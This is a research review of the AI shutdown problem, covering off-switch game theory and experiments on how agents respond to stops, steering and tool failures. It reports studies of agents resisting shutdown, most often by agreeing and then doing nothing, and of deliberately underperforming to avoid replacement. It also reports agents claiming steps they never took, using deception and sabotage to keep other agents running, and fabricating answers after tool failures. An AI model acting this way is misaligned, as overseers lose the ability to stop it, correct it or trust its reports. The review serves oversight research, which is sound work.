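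Knowledge of the switch makes deliberate resistance possible, but it can also give an agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot aims to maximize value for the human but isn't sure what U is. It can bypass the switch and act at once (worth U) or switch itself off (worth 0). It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

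Suppose the warehouse robot finds a stack of crates in an aisle. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are in the way, so that moving them is worth +10. Otherwise somebody put them there to close off a wet floor, and moving them is worth −10. The supervisor knows which is true. The robot's options are worth

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
Wait for the supervisor: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
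Switch off: 0

Waiting beats acting by 4, which is the expected loss that the supervisor's stop prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational and knows U. Its advantage over the best alternative is

Δ = min{P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0]}

The first quantity is what the robot expects to gain from good actions, here 6, and the second is what it expects to lose from bad ones, here 4. The advantage of waiting over acting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence that the crates are in the way, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

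The result holds only if the stop is evidence about U. If lightning switched the robot off 30% of the time, regardless of what the crates were for, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robot also has to be uncertain about U, because a robot that is sure of U will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If this one makes the right decision with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. That exceeds 2 only if q is above 0.6, so the supervisor has to be right more often than the robot would be by acting on its own. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

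Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

How people train the robot also affects whether it defers to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when the human makes some mistakes, a robot that learns from the human's choices will stay under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about those choices. They also point out that people forced to choose between two answers they can't compare may choose differently the next time, which looks like human error to the robot and weakens its reason to defer.

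### When the channel produces false stops

The original game assumes that every stop comes from the human. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, adds a channel that can also produce false ones. Suppose the supervisor still stops every bad action, but a fault or an intruder stops good actions with probability s. After a stop, the chance that the action was good is

P(good | stop) = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4)

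and the expected value of going ahead anyway is

10 × (0.6s − 0.4) / (0.6s + 0.4)

This is negative, and obeying is therefore best, as long as s is below two thirds.

| Good actions falsely stopped (s) | Chance the action was good, given a stop | Value of ignoring that stop | Value of waiting and obeying every stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −10 | 6 |
| 10% | 13% | −7.4 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 43% | −1.4 | 3 |
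| 67% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 55% | +0.9 | 1.2 |

The robot tolerates so many false stops because it was already unsure about the crates. If it thinks an action is good with probability p, and gains and losses are equal, the threshold is (1 − p)/p. That is 11% for a robot that is 90% confident and about 1% for one that is 99% confident. A larger potential loss raises the threshold. If the loss from moving the crates wrongly were 100 instead of 10, the robot should obey every stop, even if the channel also stopped all its good actions.

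The robot acts on its estimate of the false-stop rate, which may be wrong. If it can't tell its supervisor's stops from those caused by jams and lost links, it will treat the supervisor's stops as unreliable too. An intruder could exploit this by sending false stops until the robot starts ignoring real ones.

A robot that would otherwise ignore its supervisor's stop commands may obey them if it can verify their source. At a false-stop rate of 80%, a robot that can't check the source does best by ignoring every stop, including the supervisor's, and its average score is 2. If a signature reliably identifies the supervisor's commands, the robot can obey all the genuine stops and ignore the rest, which raises its average score to 6.

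However, an imperfect check can make the robot less obedient. Suppose the false-stop rate is 10%, and 5% of the supervisor's stops arrive unsigned because a key has expired. Without the check, the robot obeyed every stop and averaged 5.4. With the check, the robot ignores unsigned stops because they are three times as likely to be false as genuine. Its average rises to 5.8, but it now disobeys one genuine stop in twenty. An overseer who cares more about reliable stopping than about lost work should still have the robot obey stops that it doubts are genuine.

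In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt call a policy obedient only if shutdown is certain whenever the human asks for it. They prove that any policy without this guarantee can do worse than shutting down in some situation, even with a vigilant human, who asks for shutdown whenever it would be better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines errors in both directions. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking and following her answer has an expected value of 40.5 if the answer Rob gets always matches her real preference. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that he gets the opposite of her real preference, booking without asking is better.

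An agent can value information about what people want and still not defer to them. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide freely, listening would never make its expected result worse. But with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to use an agent's uncertainty to protect people from a badly specified goal. Whether Rob defers depends on its initial beliefs, which may be just as hard to specify.

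### What the agent knows and the human doesn't

An agent may have a reason to avoid being stopped if it has information the human lacks, even with a perfect channel and a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that is about to run code to delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system version the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

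| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from running the code and stops it. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and allows it. The overall average is 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The legacy cases then average +1. In the modern cases, the user stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75. But in a quarter of cases, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed user would have stopped.

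The assistant knows the same amount about its off switch under both plans. It bypasses the switch because of what it knows about the code, and because it can share that knowledge only by waiting or not waiting.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, or if it can report everything it observes. In the file example, a complete report would raise the average to 2. But partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but when the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking.

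Limited communication can have the same effect. In some games, letting the assistant send one additional message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. So an overseer can't assume that a slightly more detailed report will make an agent more willing to be stopped.

In these examples, the human and the assistant have the same payoffs, play only one round, and lose nothing by asking or answering questions. Garber and colleagues built the examples to show that such cases are possible, and leave open how often they arise naturally. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about, so a plan that maximizes them while avoiding shutdown could still be undesirable.

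### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the agent's goal is to satisfy the human. Thornley assumes only that the agent has consistent preferences and can affect its shutdown button. The agent believes the button will be pressed with probability g if it leaves the button alone, f if it tries to prevent a press, and h if it tries to cause one, where f < g < h.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will try to cause one. Suppose a robot values continued work at 10 and shutdown at 4. The chance of a press is 0.5 if the robot leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The expected values of these actions are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so the robot tries to prevent the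 press.

The theorem has six conditions. Among them, the agent must think at least one step ahead, rank options consistently, and prefer higher chances of better outcomes. It must also care only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it always either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, it must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of these pairs.

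The third theorem shows that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. For example, a robot that plans a full day of deliveries may spend its first hour blocking the button.

Training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would violate the condition that it cares only about results. Thornley also doubts developers could confirm that this dislike was general and strong enough to hold in new situations. Armstrong's corrective payments violate a different condition, because they make the agent's preferences depend on which options are available.

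Knowledge and preferences have separate roles in these theorems. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that thinks it can't affect the button has no reason to try. If it believes it can, it will try to bring about whichever outcome it prefers. The relevant knowledge is what the agent knows beforehand, not what it detects afterward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorems leave out the request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found, but also prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. A request can change an agent's preferences in the same way, because it is evidence that continuing may be harmful and because an agent that respects people's wishes may care about the request itself. Concluding that agents would resist an urgent request to stop before a catastrophe also requires assuming that they are badly mistaken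 about what people want or largely indifferent to it.

This reply is convincing for an agent that has received a clear request and cares about it. It is weaker for an agent that acts early to prevent the request, because that agent then has no request to learn from. An agent in the off-switch game would still want to hear the request, because it would learn something useful from it, but an agent with a fixed goal of its own might not.

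Thornley prefers to give up completeness, so that the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. It can then know exactly how its button works and still have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. Training for neutrality teaches it to choose each length half the time, even if nearly all the coins are out of reach in the short game. Overseers may accept that loss of usefulness in a powerful agent, but it is hard to justify in one they can already stop from outside.

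### Override as a cost for almost any settled goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to want fewer overrides, if the agent regards the goal as settled. In the crate example, a settled robot would be certain that moving the crates was worth +10. If it expected a stop 5% of the time, oversight would reduce the expected value of the task by 0.5. The robot would not tolerate any rate of false stops, because it would regard every stop as a mistake.

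An agent counts as "settled" here only if it sees no chance that an override would correct its goal or its errors in pursuing that goal. Clark also assumes that the agent has complete preferences and maximizes expected value, which excludes agents built to Thornley's proposal. For agents that are uncertain about their goals, Clark accepts the off-switch result that deferring is better, provided the human is rational and the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated.

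An agent whose goal is human welfare can still have an incentive to resist being stopped. It has no reason to kill the people who can stop it, but it may gain by making sure they never do, for instance by making itself indispensable or influencing their decisions. Usually only a few people hold the power to stop an agent, so their welfare is a small part of its goal. If ten people oversee an agent that serves a million, and each person's welfare counts equally, even the complete loss of those ten people's welfare reduces the total by only one part in 100,000.

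The argument shows that an agent has an incentive to resist, but not how strong that incentive is. The agent may lose more by resisting than it gains, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how often real systems treat their goals as settled. An agent must know that people can override it to have this incentive, but the same knowledge gives an agent that expects overrides to correct its mistakes a reason to accept them.

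### Ranking obedience above every other aim

A designer could instead rank obeying a stop command above all the agent's other goals. Benavoli and colleagues explain why just adding a fixed reward for being off doesn't work. Suppose the agent's current task is worth 10. With a reward of 20 for being off, it switches itself off when nobody has asked, and with a reward of 5, it keeps working after its supervisor tells it to stop.

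The robot therefore has to prefer being off when it is told to stop and being on otherwise. A bonus of 20 for following the instruction would work for this task, but a task worth 30 would outweigh it, and any finite bonus can be outweighed in the same way. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking instead. The robot first compares how well its options obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can justify evading a stop.

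This solves the problem in theory, but absolute priority works badly with small probabilities. If testing the radio link raises the chance that the robot obeys the next command by even one in a million, the test takes priority over any amount of work, and the robot may spend all day testing. A designer could limit the priority to commands the robot has already received, but then the robot would lose nothing by preventing commands from reaching it.

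The ranking therefore has to include keeping the switch usable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes this in its ranking. It proves that, for a single decision, the agent will wait and preserve the switch, even in the partially observable games where maximizing expected reward would lead it to act alone. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent that always allows correction may still do more harm than good.

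Absolute priority changes the agent's preferences, so the overseer doesn't have to hide the switch from it. But the agent still has to recognize a genuine command, and mistakes in recognizing one become more serious. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives a language model, could have the same absolute priority over users' requests. An intruder who forged a system prompt could then direct everything the agent did, whereas a forged halt command would make the overseer lose some work.

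## What agents have done when stopped or steered

In theory, an agent must know about a stop to resist it deliberately. In experiments, some controllers counteract interference without identifying a fault, and most language models obey most of the stops researchers announce to them.

### Compensation without detection

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a simulated floating robot to reach a point and stay within 5 centimetres of it while some of its eight thrusters failed. Each thruster delivered

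applied thrust = s·u + δ

where u is the command, s is a number between 0 and 1, and δ is unwanted extra thrust. A weak thruster has s below 1, a dead one has s at 0, and one that has jammed open adds a constant δ.

The robot had no sensor for thruster faults. During training, one network (the actor) chose the thruster commands and another (the critic) estimated how well the robot was doing. Only the critic received data on which thrusters had failed, and the robot didn't need the critic after training. With four thrusters failing at once, the robot reached its goal in 70.2% of runs. The success rate was 4.8% for a policy trained without failures and 82.4% for one that always had the true state of the thrusters.

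Even an actor with no memory succeeded in 66.4% of runs, and in 61% of runs when the thrusters failed partway through. It saw the robot's position relative to the goal, orientation and speed, but not its own earlier commands, so it couldn't compute a residual. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that the compensation is built into the policy's learned weights and doesn't depend on a running estimate of the faults. When the robot drifts off course, the policy pushes it back, whatever caused the drift.

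A controller trained this way might also counteract an override, much as the warehouse robot's controller cancelled its supervisor's speed limit. Halving a thruster's commands sets s to 0.5, just as wear can. With four thrusters weakened by random amounts, the robot still reached its goal in 96.2% of runs. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested only faults, but their result suggests that a supervisor who turned down those thrusters to keep the robot away from the goal would nearly always have failed. This inference applies only to partial overrides, because a robot can't compensate if the supervisor cuts off all eight thrusters.

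Pham, Aikins and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints to open a drawer when one joint was broken or worked only intermittently. The arm received no signal that a joint had failed, but it succeeded 93.6% of the time on average. If a supervisor locked one joint to keep the arm away from the drawer, the arm might still open it.

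Hiding the override from such a controller wouldn't help, because the controller can compensate without detecting it. The supervisor would need either to cut off enough of the machine that the controller couldn't compensate, or to train it to respond differently to overrides and faults, which requires a signal that distinguishes the two. Detection also lowered performance here. When Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a version of their robot to output a readable estimate of its faults, its success rate was 11 percentage points lower.

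### Recovery from steering

Language models sometimes recover from activation steering while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They counted a recovery when the model openly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and its last attempt was better than its first.

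Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and recovered in 3.8%, so only about half of its restarts helped. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of trials. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. In one example, Llama began answering a question about probability by listing body positions, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant answer. These figures exclude trials in which a model drifted back to the subject without saying so.

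McKenzie and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Llama. They found 26 features of its activations that differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing randomly chosen features of similar strength did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it still occurs without them.

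Llama probably detects the problem from its own text rather than from the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic text into a new conversation without steering, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered trials. About 95% of the restarts without steering worked, compared with about half of those under steering.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant Llama's text was when it continued from three different starting points under the same steering:

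| Text before the steered continuation | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Roughly half of the improvement comes from having recent on-topic text to follow. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering.

An overseer could easily increase this resistance by accident. When the prompt told Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. An operator might add that instruction just to keep answers focused, but it could also weaken a safety team's attempt to steer the model away from dangerous behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues note that recovery could protect a model from an attacker or interfere with an overseer, because the model "has no way to distinguish the two".

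Training models to detect steering made them easier to steer, and models that were better at flagging prefills were hardly any better at resisting them. These results suggest that noticing interference and resisting it are separate abilities.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known shutdown experiments, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a list of mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

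Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction said it applied even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

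Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey a stop instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers normally put their most authoritative instructions in the system prompt. It also means that an overseer should test a stop instruction in the place where it will be used.

Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the task was harmful, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. The models also had an assignment to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply, by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared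 when the researchers explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

That last result counts against self-preservation as the explanation, since a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when told it would be permanently replaced. Confusion over conflicting instructions fits most of the evidence better, though not Grok 4's behaviour after the clarification. Even if confusion is the cause, the overseer has still failed to stop the agent.

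### Ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in tasks resembling office computing. In one, an agent had to preserve the results of a long computation before a cost limit ended it. The agent could use approved tools to save its work and ask for more time, or interfere with the cost controls. Other tasks offered shortcuts that involved money, computing quotas or hidden notes.

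Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of the task had no comparable effect. Most of the tasks involved no shutdown, and some of the runs took place under rules that allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% isn't a rate of shutdown resistance.

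In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without malicious requests and found that risky actions, such as sending patient records to an outside service to save time, were common. The study is more about misbehaviour in general than about how agents respond to being stopped. The rate of risky actions depended strongly on whether the prompt presented the situation as real and on the role it gave the agent.

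### Stops whose source the agent can check

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified for software repair and Terminal-Bench 2 for command-line work, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature.

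Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues had also run the two sets of test tasks without the signature check. In a further test, they hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results that each model read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results show how much the models differed:

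| Model | Ignored or refused a real stop, with signature check | Ignored or refused a real stop, without it | Obeyed a fake stop, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
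| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 rejected nearly all the fake stops but also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones, while Gemini obeyed most stops of both kinds. With the check, both models obeyed at least 98.9% of real stops. The off-switch game predicts this pattern, because an agent that can identify its supervisor's commands has less reason to ignore them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature, because the runs with a check also named a trusted operator, listed the possible responses and included a reminder. Biyani and colleagues also didn't repeat the fake stops with the check available.

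Agents sometimes failed to comply even after an instruction had been verified. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the program had confirmed the signature. These cases made up a little under 1% of all SWE-chat tests. In one software-repair test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished repair was "unsubmitted". Some models read a warning about their computing budget as a deadline and worked faster, although the message was an instruction to stop immediately.

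Many models disobeyed without refusing. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor objected. It usually continued its task. An overseer who watched only for refusals would have missed those cases.

Compliance also depended on when the request arrived, but the direction varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because models said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disregarded 21.6% of the earliest requests and 2.9% of the latest, mainly because it found early requests more suspicious. It rarely used the signature check to resolve its doubts.

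The models may have behaved well because they recognized a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, found the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts easy to identify as tests, but rated the SWE-chat ones about as test-like as genuine deployment records. Yet the SWE-chat rate fell between the other two, so recognition doesn't obviously explain the low rates. A bigger limitation is that each test recorded only how a model responded after a request arrived. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score perfectly.

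### Leaving the decision to the agent

Agents resist much more often when a person leaves the decision to them. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, an agent discovered through its own checks that solving a problem would lead to its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. A simulated person then left the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent had to report faults in its own dose checks.

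Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They use the term for behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the change to the agent, whatever the agent's motive. In 70% of these cases, the step the person needed never happened.

These rates aren't comparable with the 1% to 4% in Biyani and colleagues' tests, where the models received a direct order. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the main scenarios to encourage self-preservation and counted hesitation as a mild form of it. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Many overseers would welcome that response, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable.

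They then changed one condition at a time in 12 of the scenarios. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed step fell from 24% to 12%. The prospect of being seen made no significant difference. Results varied by model, and none of the changes had much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Making the shutdown happen by default also helped. When the agent had to carry out the shutdown itself, it blocked it in 82% of self-preservation cases, usually by agreeing and then doing nothing. When the shutdown was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, the agent objected slightly more often but blocked it in fewer than half of cases. This supports placing the stop outside the agent, though a scheduled job that the agent can cancel is a weak version of an external stop.

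Agents also behaved differently depending on what they learned about the consequences. They deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 5% of episodes when the score had no consequences, and in 24% when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion. Consequences for other people mattered too. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An overseer can remove that reason for resisting by copying the notes first.

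The results are discouraging for overseers who rely on agents to report their own stops. In the episodes with self-preservation, agents' words matched their actions only 43% of the time. In 35%, the agent promised to take a step but never did. In another 9%, or about 2.4% of all episodes, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking agents' statements against records that the agents can't alter.

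### Agents that switch off other agents

Overseers may also ask one agent to stop another. Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned agents to supervise a partner system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report based on an article in the German newspaper Bild. Some cited ethics or a right to self-defence, and one said the shutdown would be comparable to murder if it destroyed the partner's memory or identity.

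Press accounts disagree about what the 38% figure measures. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, describes it as the share of agents that sabotaged their own shutdown. The difference matters because an agent that protects a partner may be acting on a moral view about the partner and have no concern for itself. Without details of the models, instructions and comparison conditions, the figure is a reason for further testing but not a dependable estimate.

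*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research in which leading models used deception and sabotage to keep other models from being turned off. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to shut down a related agent, such as a copy of themselves, 70% of the self-preservation cases involved direct interference. An overseer who uses one agent to shut down another should therefore have a second way to stop both.

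### What no experiment has isolated

In all of these shutdown tests, the models learned of the stop from the researchers, a message or their own tools. The tests can therefore show how often informed agents resist, but not whether the information made them resist. Being informed of a stop isn't enough to produce resistance, since every model that Biyani and colleagues tested complied with most requests when it could check the signature. The thruster experiments suggest that a controller could also resist an override without being informed of it, if it responds to overrides as it does to faults.

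None of these studies compares an announced interruption with an unannounced one while holding everything else fixed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closest. They gave some agents a version of each task with an added threat to their existence, and the threat had no clear effect on how often the agents took the shortcut. But they did not vary whether the agent knew that somebody had interrupted it. The earlier drone experiments did vary whether the drone received an override signal, but they measured collisions rather than resistance.

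In an experiment at Anthropic, several agents shared a computer system, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, nobody told them that the others existed. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), they concluded that rivals were deliberately disrupting their work, and began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. The interference came from other agents rather than an overseer, and the agents' goals did conflict, but an agent that notices a hidden override could make a similar mistake about who is responsible.

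A direct test could use an agent that loses access to a tool halfway through a job. One group would learn that their overseer had withdrawn the tool, and another would see only that it had stopped working. Researchers would count how many agents in each group tried to regain access. If 1.4% of the informed agents did so, as in the SWE-chat tests, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high among the uninformed agents.

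Even that test would change two things at once, because an agent that receives a message from its overseer learns both what happened and that someone with authority wants it to stop. A third group of agents could learn that a person had cut off the tool, but not who or why. If that group resisted more than the agents that saw only a broken tool, noticing an interruption would itself be a cause of resistance. If it resisted less than those agents but more than the fully informed ones, overseers would have good reason to announce their stops and identify themselves.

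## Announced and silent failures in tool-using agents

An overseer who hides a stop from an agent may get false reports from it. Suppose the warehouse company's supplies agent checks the stock of packing film before ordering more, and the overseer cuts off its access to the stock database. If the database returns an error, the agent can report that it couldn't check. But if it returns what looks like an ordinary empty list, the agent may order 40 rolls and report that there was none in stock.

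The closest evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break an agent's tools and record how the agent responds. Three studies from late 2026 compare signalled failures, which return an error message, with silent failures, which look like successes.

### Whether agents notice a problem

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. Three of the four faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

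Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |

The middle row is less impressive given the last row, because if 5% of normal-looking results were wrong, about 90% of the agents' warnings about such results would be false alarms.

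Detection rates for the three error messages were within a percentage point of one another, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than the content of the result. Telling two of the models to check each result against their expectations didn't help. They noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

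Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent that changes its next action has detected a fault.

Wrong values did little visible damage. Trials with a wrong value left files and accounts in the same state as a separate fault-free trial 60.4% of the time, and two fault-free trials matched each other only 63.3% of the time. But this comparison misses cases where an agent reads a wrong value and misinforms its user without writing the value anywhere.

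These figures are based on what the agents wrote. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, classified whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. Its classifications matched a human coder's in 86% of 92 trials. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing, so the true detection rates may be higher.

### What agents say when they have no answer

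Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model reports after a tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of an account. The model had to call a tool to answer, but the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the tool hadn't supplied or blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

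The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tools were supposed to be able to answer. With a typical deployment prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of answers were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| Tool's response | Marked as an error? | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 0.0% |
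| Response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| Empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Expected field missing | No | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | No | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | No | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | No | 45.3% |

Each row covers 86 questions, so the two zeros together are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. The redacted value produced the worst result, and it most resembles an overseer's block because it suggests that somebody withheld the information on purpose. However, its count includes answers that gave "[REDACTED]" as if it were the value, which is less dangerous than inventing a bank balance.

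Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. It listed what counted as a failed retrieval and required the model to write a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The new prompt fixed 92 answers and spoiled one.

When the model was told to verify the result but given no way to declare failure, 4.5% to 6.5% of its answers were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needs an accepted alternative to answering. They checked the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

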